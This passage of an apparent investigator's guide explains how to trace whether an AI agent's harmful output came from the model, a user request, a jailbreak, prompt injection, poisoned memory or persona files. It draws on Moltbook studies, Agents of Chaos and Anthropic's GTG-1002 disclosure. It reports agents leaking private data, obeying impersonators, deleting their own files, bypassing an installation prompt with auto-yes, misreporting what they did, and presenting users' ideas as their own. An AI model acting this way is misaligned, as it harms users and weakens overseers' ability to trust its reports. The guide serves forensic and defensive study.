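The test relies on OpenClaw's periodic wake-up, also called a heartbeat. Moltbook's instructions told agents to wait at least four hours between visits, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals. People prompt their agents whenever they like, which should make the intervals uneven. Li measures the unevenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

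CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

Because this is a ratio, it has the same meaning for an agent that posts hourly as for one that posts daily. Two short invented series show how it behaves:

| Gaps between posts (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.2 | 4.04 | 0.10 | about 0.03 |
| 0.2, 9, 1, 14, 0.5 | 4.94 | 5.59 | about 1.1 |

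The accounts post almost equally often, but only one posts on a regular schedule. Li treats a CoV below 0.5 as a sign that an agent is running by itself and a CoV above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting. Values in between are inconclusive.

The full dataset covers fourteen days and contains 226,938 posts. Li left out comments, because agents often comment in reaction to something, and ignored gaps of less than a second between posts, because these were probably duplicates. Only authors with at least five posts qualified, which left 9,838 of 55,932. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5, 54.8% scored above 1.0, and the remaining 29.9% fell in the unclear range.

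Even if the test worked perfectly, these figures would describe accounts, not individual posts. If an agent posts every four hours for 80 hours, and its owner adds one handwritten post 90 minutes after one of the agent's, the CoV rises from 0 to only about 0.16, so the account still looks very regular. An investigator interested in that one post would learn more by noticing that it falls outside the schedule and then looking for what triggered it. The furniture maker's agent may not have sent enough emails to establish a schedule.

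A high score also doesn't show whether a person wrote the posts or prompted the agent to write them. Li says the method detects human influence but not the intent behind it, so a high score could also come from an operator testing a new agent.

### What the shutdown can validate

Li had no posts of known origin to check the test against, so Li used an outage instead. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January. The site reset every agent's login token before it returned, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected people who were actively prompting their agents to return first. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with "36.9% overall".

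Li doesn't define this comparison figure. It matches an earlier version of the analysis, which covered ten days and required only three posts per author. In that version, 2,877 of the 7,807 authors (36.9%) scored above 1.0. In the fourteen-day data, 54.8% did. With that baseline, the difference between the early returners and everyone else falls from 51 percentage points to 33. The 87.7% might also change if Li recalculated it with the longer data and the five-post minimum.

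The outage may also have created some of the irregularity. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the gap left by the shutdown. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, and its record has ten such gaps plus one of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the outage. Its CoV would be about 1.5, so the test would classify a perfectly regular agent as human-prompted. But the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart, and a gap that long would raise the CoV to about 1.9.

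Authors who posted both before and after the shutdown have this gap in their records, and those who joined afterwards don't. If most of the early returners had posted before the shutdown, it could explain much of their irregular timing. This would fit another of Li's checks, in which the share of authors with regular timing was as low as 9.2% in windows before the shutdown and peaked at 47.9% after the restart. Li attributes this partly to newly registered agents. A fair comparison would exclude the shutdown from every author's record, or calculate each author's score only from posts before it.

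Even if the agents that returned early really were more irregular, their early return wouldn't show who wrote their posts. Every agent needed a person to reconnect it, so an early return shows only that its owner was paying attention at the time. An owner might reconnect the agent within an hour and then leave it alone for a week.

The other signals give the test little support. Li had a language model score posts for promotion, generic wording and other supposed signs of human influence, and examined the owners' Twitter accounts. In the ten-day version, 18.3% of the most regular authors and 28.5% of the most irregular had owners with no followers, which Li presented as agreement between independent signals. In the fourteen-day version, Li reports that timing has almost no association with content or ownership (Cramér's V of 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1). Li uses the shutdown as the main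 validation in that version, so the problems with the shutdown comparison weaken the whole test.

### Irregular agents and regular people

*Autoreflection* (2026) criticises Li's inference. An agent may post off schedule because another user mentions it, because an outside event triggers a run, or because the site limits its requests and it has to retry. It may also fail to post because its owner's laptop shuts down, because the account runs out of paid tokens, or because it visits Moltbook and decides not to.

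In simple models, these habits could raise an agent's CoV to 1.0 or higher without anyone prompting it. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of earlier visits, the CoV of its gaps is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half its visits will have a CoV of about 0.71, in the unclear range. One that posts on a tenth of them will have a CoV of about 0.95, and with only a few posts on record, chance can push it over 1.0. If an agent instead reacts to independent events at random times, the standard deviation of the gaps equals their mean, so the expected CoV is 1.0. It is higher if the events come in clusters, as replies in a lively discussion do.

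Moltbook's check-in schedule changed during Li's study. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the site's instruction files and found that on 5 February the site shortened the interval between check-ins from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that followed both schedules exactly, with ten four-hour gaps and then forty 30-minute gaps, would score about 1.2.

The same researchers calculated the CoV for the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of a 40-day period. By a threshold of 0.7, 99 were irregular, but the researchers took the timing as evidence of automation. The median gap between actions was under four minutes for these agents, and the busiest one performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The accounts had a high CoV because they worked in bursts too fast for a person, separated by long pauses.

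This isn't a direct replication of Li's test, because Zerhoudi and colleagues chose the agents by their total activity, including comments, and very active accounts are unusual. But in a population like this one, an investigator could learn almost nothing from irregular timing. Even if every human-prompted account were irregular, 99% of the automated ones would be too. Automation also doesn't imply that a model decided anything, since an account with gaps of a hundredth of a second may be running a script that posts ready-made text.

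*Autoreflection* gives regular timing more weight, since hardly anyone could post on the exact minute of every hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. Round-the-clock activity, like the 59-hour record in the matplotlib case, is also hard for one person to sustain by hand. But a person can write posts in advance and schedule them, and Li acknowledges that operators could also schedule prompts to imitate a heartbeat. Regular timing is therefore good evidence that software sent the posts, but much weaker evidence about who decided what they would say. *When Agents Talk* (2026) adds that Moltbook agents act within files written by people. These files can tell an agent to manipulate or spam others, and the agent would still post at regular times.

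### Coordinated accounts and viral posts

Timing is more persuasive evidence in Li's analysis of four accounts that produced 131,399 comments, about a third of all comments in the first ten days. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Nearly all their activity was on 5 February. Li concludes that one person controlled all four.

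These accounts often commented within seconds of each other, which suggests a common script. Independent agents that watch for new posts could also arrive that close together, but these accounts commented an average of about twelve minutes after a post appeared, so the repeated overlap is harder to explain by chance. We can't tell from the timing whether the operator wrote the comments, had a model write them, or filled in a template.

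Li's argument about Moltbook's most famous content is weaker. Li searched for the earliest appearance of six themes, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans. Three came from accounts with irregular timing, one came from an account whose timing was unclear, and two came from accounts that had posted too little to classify. Li emphasises that none came from a clearly regular account, and calls the viral narratives "overwhelmingly human-driven".

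In the ten-day data behind this result, only 26.5% of classifiable authors were regular. Four authors picked at random would have a 29% chance of including no regular author, so the result isn't surprising even if timing is unrelated to viral content. A keyword search can also misidentify where an idea began. The earliest post on consciousness that Li found discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

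Li also uses the writing style as evidence. The founding post of Crustafarianism announced that 63 seats for prophets remained, and Li considers its absurd humour and precise numbers typical of human writing. Language models can easily produce both. Zhang and colleagues say the agents developed the religion spontaneously, and count 50 religion-related communities. The public posts aren't enough to settle this disagreement. An investigator tracing the founding post would need the model calls behind it and whatever the agent's owner had told the agent beforehand.

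The share of posts with anti-human content fell from 0.43% before the shutdown to 0.14% after it, and Li infers that these posts depended on people who had to reconnect their agents. But the share of posts with the phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 7.0%, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share how they had helped their humans. A drop after the shutdown therefore doesn't show that humans prompted the posts. The topics may have become less popular, or different agents may have returned.

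### People posting through agent accounts

Security researchers found more direct evidence that people could pose as agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes a key, visible in the website's code, that gave anyone read and write access to the entire database. Wiz also found that a person could post as an "AI agent" by sending a basic web request, without running a model. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that outsiders could use the exposed database to take over agents' accounts and post whatever they wanted. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* says that 404 Media independently confirmed that the agents' keys were accessible.

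These findings show that people could write posts under an agent's name, but not how many did. Wiz counted 1.5 million registered agents and only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. In a Wiz blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli, the company's head of threat exposure, concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio is better evidence that people directed or ignored many agents than that they wrote for them, since one person is unlikely to write every post for 88 accounts. Li found only 55,932 authors in fourteen days, so many registered agents may never have posted.

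A harmful post made while the database was open could have come from the agent, its owner or any stranger who had obtained the key. The stored post isn't reliable either. Nagli told Fortune that he could have edited any existing post on the site, and that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person posing as one had written it. The model provider's log is the better record to check because a breach at Moltbook would not affect it.

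Later checks on the site did not solve the problem. On 25 February, after Li's study period, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle before a new post became visible. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% in the following week, although Moltbook had also relaxed its rules on following other agents. *When Agents Talk* reports that people bypassed agent verification to run spam and prompt-injection campaigns. A person can have a model solve the puzzle and then post their own text, so even a working check gives little evidence of who wrote a post.

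Other researchers have therefore been cautious about drawing conclusions from Moltbook. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents and that some content may come from humans imitating agents. It treats its results as patterns on the platform, not as reliable evidence of how agents behave independently.

Writing style may help to identify an unusual post. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) trained a classifier to identify which account wrote a text. It was right 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit. Post length varied 36% less within a Moltbook account than within a Reddit account, as one might expect if each agent runs on a fixed system prompt. However, Li concluded that Moltbook authors had no consistent topical or stylistic signature. Li measured similarity in meaning, which can miss habits such as sentence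 length.

If an agent has written two hundred emails in one style and the threat is in another, the investigator has a reason to check for a human author. A change of model or a new persona file could also explain the difference. An agent will probably keep its usual style when someone tells it to make a threat, so a matching style is no evidence against a user request. The classifier learned to tell accounts apart, which is a different task from spotting a human's post within an agent's account.

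### A shopping app that ran on human labour

Agents sometimes use false human identities, but companies have also presented human work as AI. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Nate had raised $40 million on the claim that its AI could complete purchases across online shops by itself once a customer pressed "buy".

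The indictment, as Fortune (2025) describes it, alleges that the technology never completed purchases consistently and that the actual automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Prosecutors say hundreds of contractors did the work. Combs (2025), in *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged*, quotes court documents stating that the contractors were in the Philippines and Romania and that bots completed some of the orders. These are allegations, but they show why an investigator should ask how each transaction took place. A company can use people, simple scripts and AI for the same service, and the customer receives the same product whichever one completed the order.

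The purchases themselves did not reveal the workers. In 2022, three years before the charges, the news site The Information reported that Nate was using human labour. Combs writes that Saniger came under scrutiny after a natural disaster struck the Philippines. According to the indictment, as quoted by GMA Network, the workers secretly imitated the automation users believed they were getting, and Saniger justified his secrecy by calling the automation data a trade secret.

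An investigator who suspects something similar should ask for that data, along with payroll records, contractor agreements and the logins that staff use to complete tasks. The investigator can also check when the service slows down. If it slows down whenever a storm or public holiday affects one city, while its model provider and servers are working normally, people in that city are probably doing some of the work.

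## Checking user messages and text from third parties

Once the provider's log shows that the model wrote the threat to the sales manager, the investigator must find out whether anyone asked for it. The request could have come from the clerk, an outsider who wrote an email or a web page, or someone whose words entered the agent's memory weeks earlier. All of this text reaches the model in one long input, so the investigator must trace each passage to its source.

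| Source | Where to look | What comes before the harmful step | What it means to find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain request** | User messages in every channel; definitions of scheduled jobs | A message that asks for the act, or for something that includes it | A complete record nearly rules it out. A partial one leaves open a request in another channel or session |
| **Jailbreak** | User messages, often much earlier ones | A false role or purpose, or several small tasks whose results fit together | A complete record helps only if someone reads all the sessions together. In a partial one, the harmful step may look like the agent's own idea |
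| **Prompt injection** | Tool results: emails, pages, files | A tool call that fetched the text, then a change of plan | A complete record nearly rules it out. One missing page or attachment leaves it open |
| **Poisoned memory** | Memory files and notes that the agent retrieved | A retrieved note, perhaps with nothing else unusual in the session | Even a complete transcript of one session isn't enough without the memory as it stood that night |

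Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that someone asked for the threat, and would notice a request in the record 95% of the time. Finding none in a complete record lowers the chance to about 5%. If the record covers only 60% of what the model read, and the request is equally likely to be in any part of it, the chance falls only to about 30%. This assumes the gaps are accidental. If the furniture maker chose which sessions to hand over, finding no request in them is very weak evidence that nobody made one.

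### Requests that the agent simply met

Investigators can miss a plain request because it doesn't sound harmful or because it came through an unexpected channel. *Agents of Chaos*, the study with the mail-server case, includes requests of both kinds. The study ran six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, with email, Discord, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail.

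The agents followed most requests from people other than their owners, unless the request looked openly suspicious. One researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email, said that time was short, and asked for a list of recent messages to search. Ash gave him 124 email records, mostly unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused when someone asked for the Social Security number in an email. When the same person asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number, bank details and medical information unredacted. An investigator who searched the user messages for "Social Security number" would find only the request that Jarvis refused.

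The study also shows why a display name is poor evidence of who made a request. A researcher changed their Discord name to Chris, the name of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's ID number hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, then deleted its memory and persona files and handed over administrative access. Someone who exported only the first channel would conclude that the agent had resisted the attack. The furniture maker's investigator should therefore collect every channel and compare account IDs.

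On another occasion, two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner shut one of them down. It turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them talking.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers were trying to cause them and ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. They report that humans initiated most of the agents' actions and that the agents rarely used their scheduling tools to work independently. This is a reason to look for a human request first, although agents with twenty people prodding them will receive many requests.

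### False context and divided tasks

Some jailbreaks are easy to spot because the text is odd. Others give a false but believable context, such as a claim that the user has permission or that the work is only a test. The user may make this claim once, at the start, after which every later message looks routine. An investigator should list the claims that users make about themselves and their purpose, and check them against contracts, staff lists and calendars. The investigator should do the same with claims in the system prompt, because an operator can place a jailbreak there.

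A user can instead divide a harmful task into parts. *BraveGuard* (2026), which trains models to monitor computer-using agents, includes an example of data theft split into steps that resemble routine compliance work. No step is clearly malicious by itself, and the harm is visible only across the whole run. *FragBench* (2026) covers attacks split across sessions, so a complete transcript of one session can look innocent.

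For example, the clerk might ask for a list of the supplier's customers on Monday, ask why the sales manager was away in spring on Tuesday, and ask for help with a stern final reminder in a third session. Each request has an ordinary explanation, but together they supply most of the material for the threat. To find this pattern, the investigator can start with the finished email, list the information it required, and trace when the agent collected each item and who asked for it.

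Pressure can also build up within one conversation. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told Ash that it had violated his privacy and rejected every remedy it offered. Ash removed names from its memory, showed him what it had changed and finally agreed to leave the server. The investigator has to read the exchange from the beginning, because the last message before a concession does little to explain it.

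### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Attackers both gave false context and divided up tasks in a campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

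The attackers claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping to test defences. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic says instead that they told Claude it was an employee of a cybersecurity firm. They may have done both, but Anthropic published no prompts that would show whether they did. The attackers' scaffold split each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking passwords, and gave these to subagents without information about their wider purpose. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection.

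Anthropic says that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently, an estimate based on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic originally wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day.) People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

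Requests at that speed are good evidence that software was running the attack, but they don't show how important the human part was. One person's approval of an intrusion may matter more than a thousand scans. The full report attributes 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work to Claude, while the announcement attributes the same share of the whole campaign to it. The tactical share leaves out building the scaffold. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that humans did it (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*).

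Klein could see from Anthropic's usage logs that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only Claude usage, so its logs would not show work the attackers did elsewhere. Claude's outputs also needed checking. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so an investigator who relied on its reports to count break-ins would have counted too many.

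Outsiders mostly criticised how little of this they could check. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations look for the same attacker. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for its disclosure but wrote that outsiders couldn't tell how often humans had intervened or which tasks AI had accelerated. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get models to comply so often when those models refuse other people. The false context and the divided tasks could explain the difference, but outsiders can't test that without the prompts.

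The dispute over autonomy hardly affects the conclusion about the cause. People chose the victims, deceived the model and approved the attacks, so this was a user request with a jailbreak, whether Claude did 50% of the work or 90%. Claude's high share of the work matters more for how an investigator reads the transcript. If an agent works for four hours after a two-minute instruction, the request may be thousands of lines before the harmful step. Such cases may be becoming more common. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) quotes a later Anthropic report in which humans often oversaw attacks while AI carried out large parts of them.

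### Instructions inside emails, pages and files

If a prompt injection caused the threat, the transcript should show the agent opening an email, page or file, then changing its plan in a way that no user message explains. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives a hypothetical example. While investigating why a user called Bob can't log in, a help-desk agent reads a log entry from an outside address claiming that Bob is an administrator who needs more privileges for a test. The agent changes its plan, gives Bob administrator rights and saves a note that he has them. The user asked only about a failed login, and the investigator can identify the log entry after which the agent's goal changed.

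Real transcripts may contain dozens of tool results between the last user message and the harmful step. To narrow them down, an investigator can list the distinctive elements of the harmful act and find where each first appears. If the sales manager's sick leave first appears in one of her own old emails, that email supplied a fact. If the plan to write to all her customers first appears on a web page that the agent opened eleven minutes before the threat, the page may have supplied the instruction. The investigator should search for the idea as well as the exact words, since the model may have paraphrased or translated them. If the plan first appears in the model's own output, the investigator has not yet found anything in the session that explains it.

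A suspicious sequence of events can occur without anyone having planted an instruction. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed 107 unauthorised software components after reading routine content written without hostile intent. It also attempted a command that needed administrator rights. When an installation stopped at a safety prompt, the agent reran the command with an option that answered "yes" automatically. The closest category for this case is unprompted action, with a note of what the agent had read.

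The study links each of its claims to a specific record and separates what the logs show from what the researchers infer. For example, the chat log shows that the lead researcher wrote "continué" to the agent, but the researchers inferred that it meant "keep talking" and not "go ahead" from how the lead researcher usually wrote in two languages. An investigator deciding whether the clerk's "fine, do it" approved a threat needs to separate evidence from inference in the same way.

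### Memory from earlier sessions

The help-desk agent's note about Bob would cause trouble again in later sessions, when nobody could see the log entry it was based on. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* defines memory poisoning as an attacker writing to an agent's memory information that the agent later treats as authoritative when deciding what it may do. Outsiders can sometimes write to this memory without breaking in. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked two agents she didn't own to remember their conversations, and each created a memory file for her.

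*The Misattribution Gap* (2026) studied what happens when investigators overlook this possibility. In its attack, someone uploads what looks like a company policy to a memory that several agents share. In later sessions, the agents retrieve the text as trusted context, with no record of who supplied it. The resulting behaviour looks like misalignment, as if the model itself had harmful aims. In all 64 documented failures, an automated attribution system confidently attributed the failure to the model. Four safety classifiers, one of them trained on memory poisoning, detected nothing at 510 checkpoints.

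All 64 failures came from poisoned memory, so the result shows how often the system missed that cause. It doesn't show how well the system recognises a faulty model or how common poisoned memory is outside the laboratory. If the system blames the model whatever the cause, its verdict is worthless as evidence. An investigator therefore shouldn't accept a tool's finding that the model was at fault unless someone has tested the tool on cases with a known memory attack.

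Reading the memory files may not be enough to find the problem. *MemForm* (2026) tested attacks in which the agent forms the bad memory from manipulated experience. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the resulting memory supported the behaviour the attacker wanted in 59% to 69% of eligible queries, depending on the type of attack. This support was associated with changes in the agent's behaviour, but *MemForm* doesn't claim to show that it caused them. So a note that recommends threats is a strong lead, but the investigator still has to test whether the agent would have made the threat without it.

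A harmful note can arise without an attacker. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that learn from their own activity, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely than intended. The furniture maker might once have told the agent to contact a supplier's customers about a recalled hinge. If the agent saved this as a general way to handle difficult suppliers, that note could later contribute to the threat. Chen and colleagues recommend tracing a piece of information from step to step and identifying where its role changed, for instance from a fact to an instruction.

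That requires records from the session in which the agent wrote the note. OpenClaw by default keeps memory files longer than transcripts, so the note can easily remain after those records are gone. The investigator may then be able to show that the note contributed to the threat, but not who put it there.

### Why the agent's reasoning can mislead

An agent's reasoning isn't enough to show whether an idea was its own, because agents also describe other people's suggestions as their own thoughts. For example, an agent that writes "I think a warning to her customers would work" may be repeating someone else's suggestion.

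*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added bad advice from the user to tasks from six existing benchmarks. The advice, such as a suggestion to repair the wrong part of a program, was confident and plausible, but the agent was free to ignore it. All five models tested did worse overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on tasks in a command-line environment fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

Wu and colleagues examined agents' work on real software bugs to see whom the agents credited with bad advice. A language model extracted statements such as "I think" or "the user suggested" and checked which of them concerned the advice. It did the same for runs without the advice, since an agent might have the same idea independently or the language model might make mistakes. When the user had given the advice, the rate of first-person statements about it more than doubled in both models the researchers compared.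 In one case the user had blamed a function called "stack", and Gemini 3.5 Flash described this as its own "gut feeling".

When the agents wrongly complied with advice, they appealed to the user's authority in only about 2% to 10% of cases. By far the most common pattern was to accept the advice as fact without examining it. In customer-service tasks, three Gemini models usually recognised the problem in their reasoning, but in 23% to 34% of those cases they never told the user. The visible chat and the reasoning can therefore give different impressions of the same decision, and neither reliably shows whose idea the action was.

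These experiments involved mistaken technical advice, and a language model did the sorting, so the rates may differ for harmful requests. Still, if the agent describes the threat as its own idea in its reasoning, that is very weak evidence against a user request or a prompt injection.

An agent's later description of its actions can be even less accurate. In the mail-server case from *Agents of Chaos*, Ash posted online the day after obeying the request that the episode confirmed it would refuse harmful requests. Ash had also claimed to have deleted a secret, but it had removed only its local mail setup, and its owner could still read the secret in the online mailbox.

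### Measuring which text mattered

A more direct approach is to remove parts of the input and see what happens to the output. This is called context attribution, and it works as follows:

1. Recover the exact input for the step where the threat first appeared, preferably from the provider's log.
2. Divide it into parts, such as the clerk's message, each email and each memory note.
3. Have the same model calculate the probability of the threat given the full input. The model does this one word or word fragment at a time, and the logarithms of those probabilities add up to the logarithm for the whole text.
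4. Remove one part, keep everything else the same, and calculate the probability again.
5. Repeat this for every part and rank the parts by how far the probability fell.

For part *i*, the effect is

*D*<sub>i</sub> = log *P*(threat, given the full input) − log *P*(threat, given the input without part *i*)

With natural logarithms, a *D* of 2.1 means that the threat becomes about eight times less likely when the part is missing. The following figures are invented:

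| Part removed | *D* for the whole email | *D* for the words that make the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Old email about the manager's sick leave | 11.5 | 0.3 |
| Memory note about difficult suppliers | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| The manager's refusal | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| The clerk's message | 1.1 | 0.4 |

When the investigator scores the whole email, the old message about sick leave ranks first, because the model copied dates and details from it that it could hardly have guessed. But if the investigator scores only the words that make the email a threat ("unless the refund arrives by Friday"), the old message barely matters, and removing the memory note makes those words about 490 times less likely. So the choice of words to score can determine whether the method finds the source of the facts or the source of the threat.

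Removing one part at a time can also miss a cause that appears twice. If a web page and a memory note contain the same instruction, the model can still follow one when the other is missing, and both may score close to zero. The remedy is to remove them together. Twenty parts can be kept or removed in more than a million combinations, so in practice the investigator tests a random selection and estimates a weight for each part:

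log *P*(threat) ≈ *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if part *i* stays in the input and 0 if it doesn't. This simple sum still handles duplicated causes badly, so parts with similar instructions should go into one group before the test.

*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) compares an attack with and without a poisoned memory record. A group of agents answered a medical question about which drug to avoid in a patient with heart disease, while a malicious agent argued for the wrong answer. Without the poisoned record, the other agents rejected its claim and kept the correct answer. With the record, one of them acknowledged the danger of the drug that was the correct answer, but followed the stored guidance and chose the wrong one.

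The study also measured attention, an internal quantity that reflects how much the model draws on each part of its input. The poisoned record received 2.6 times as much attention as the rest of the memory. That fits the explanation, but a passage can receive attention without affecting the answer. The changed answer is better evidence that the record mattered, though it comes from a single question.

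Sometimes it is easier to neutralise a passage than to remove it. When Wu and colleagues named the bad advice in the system prompt and told Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore it, the success rate on command-line tasks recovered from 36.0% to 65.2%, close to the original 67.4%. This is good evidence that the advice had caused most of the drop. It is harder to be certain that advice caused the failure in a single case. Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly better on one set of programming tasks with bad advice than without it, yet it failed 6.5% of the tasks it had solved before. Some of these changes could be due to chance, so an investigator who can compare only outputs, not probabilities, needs to run each version repeatedly.

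Context attribution also requires the same model the agent used and an interface that returns the probability of a given text, which a provider may not offer. Even with both, the top-ranked part may be the agent's own earlier reasoning. The investigator then has to repeat the test on that reasoning until it leads to text from outside the agent or no earlier source can be found.

Before trusting the ranking, the investigator can test the method on the same agent with harmless outputs whose cause is known. For example, they can make many copies of the input, add a request for an unusual greeting to one of the emails in each copy, and count how often the method ranks that email first. If it does so in only 70 of 100 trials, a high rank in the real case still needs support from other records.

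## Checking the system prompt and persona files

If neither the clerk's messages nor anything the agent read contains a request for the threat, the investigator should check the standing instructions next. The operator could have given the model a ruthless character in a persona file. The sales manager who received the email can't see these instructions, so she may reasonably think that the model itself is ruthless.

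Even harmless text in a system prompt can mislead people about where a model got its information. A 2026 system prompt for Anthropic's model Claude, collected by the software developer Simon Willison, includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June and restored it on 1 July. Both events happened after Claude's training data ends, so Claude can confirm them only because of the notice. A user who asked about the suspension would probably assume that Claude had learned about it in training.

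### Who can write the standing instructions

The operator usually writes only part of the system prompt. In OpenClaw, the project supplies the default persona files and some skills, which are files of guidance for particular tasks. Skills also add text to the prompt, so a harmful line may come from a skill the operator installed without reading.

An employee or an intruder with a stolen login can change the prompt without permission. In February 2025, the chatbot Grok, which xAI runs on the social network X, told users it had instructions to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Czopek, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, replied that an employee had changed the prompt thinking it would help, and that the company had reverted the change.

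The agent may also have written parts of its persona files. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), an OpenClaw user explains that the agent updates its seven standing files by itself. Its SOUL.md was still mostly the stock version, with a short section on what it had learned. The user's profile in USER.md had grown much more and included a "strategic decision filter" that the user had never dictated.

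Gruber and Hilgert note that OpenClaw puts MEMORY.md, the agent's file of selected memories, into the system prompt. A remark the agent noted in one session can therefore act as a standing instruction in the next.

### What a harmful line looks like

| Kind of text | In the file | In the version history |
|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreak** | A false role or permission, or a claim that the model's usual rules don't apply; perhaps no mention of any particular harm | Often there from the start, or added soon after the model refused something |
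| **Hostile instruction** | The act or the target, such as an order to threaten suppliers who refuse refunds | A deliberate edit, often shortly before the first harmful act |
| **Mild persona** | Ordinary traits such as persistence, bluntness or loyalty | Possibly weeks old, with many harmless sessions before the harmful one |
| **Leftover line** | Text that contradicts newer instructions or refers to something obsolete | Present in an old version, then absent, then back after a software update |
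| **Unauthorised line** | Anything; the wording may look normal | An edit that skipped the usual review, or no entry at all |

A jailbreak in the system prompt often only stops the model from refusing requests. Some chatbots sold to criminals are commercial models with such a prompt, and their customers still have to ask for what they want. If the furniture maker's prompt contains a jailbreak but doesn't mention threats, the investigator should recheck the clerk's messages for a plain request that the model would normally have refused.

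Mild personas are the hardest to judge. For example, SOUL.md might describe the agent as a tough negotiator who never lets a debt go. If the agent then blackmails a debtor, the operator can honestly say they never wanted that, and the same file may also have produced two hundred polite reminders. The SOUL.md of MJ Rathbun, the agent in the matplotlib case, is hard to judge for the same reason. The investigator has to compare the agent's behaviour with and without the persona, because reading the file more closely won't show whether it mattered.

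### Which instructions take priority

AI companies publish which instructions their models should prioritise, which helps an investigator judge whether a model behaved as its maker intended. In the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's fixed root rules come first, followed by its system-level rules, instructions from developers who build on the model, instructions from users, and default guidelines that developers and users can change. An operator's persona file would normally rank with the developer's instructions. Emails, web pages and other tool results have no authority by default.

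Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude gives the most trust to Anthropic, then operators, then users, though this isn't a strict hierarchy. Operators can restrict Claude or give it a persona, but they can't turn it against the basic interests of the users it is talking to. Anthropic revises the constitution, so an investigator should consult the version in force on the day of the incident.

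Suppose the operator's persona file called for threats, the clerk asked for a polite reminder, and the agent sent a threat. The agent followed the operator's instructions over the user's, as the published order of priority generally provides. But the developer's rules against serious harm rank above the operator's instructions, so the model should have refused. The persona file would explain where the idea of a threat came from, but the investigator would still need to find out why the model complied.

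Suppose the system prompt forbade any contact with a supplier's customers, but the agent emailed them because the clerk asked it to. Either the model put the clerk's request above the system prompt, or it never received the prohibition. OpenClaw, for example, doesn't give SOUL.md to subagents, so a subagent that wrote the email wouldn't have received a prohibition in that file.

These documents set out how developers want models to behave, but ordinary models don't always behave that way. So a model that obeys a hostile persona file hasn't necessarily had its refusals removed.

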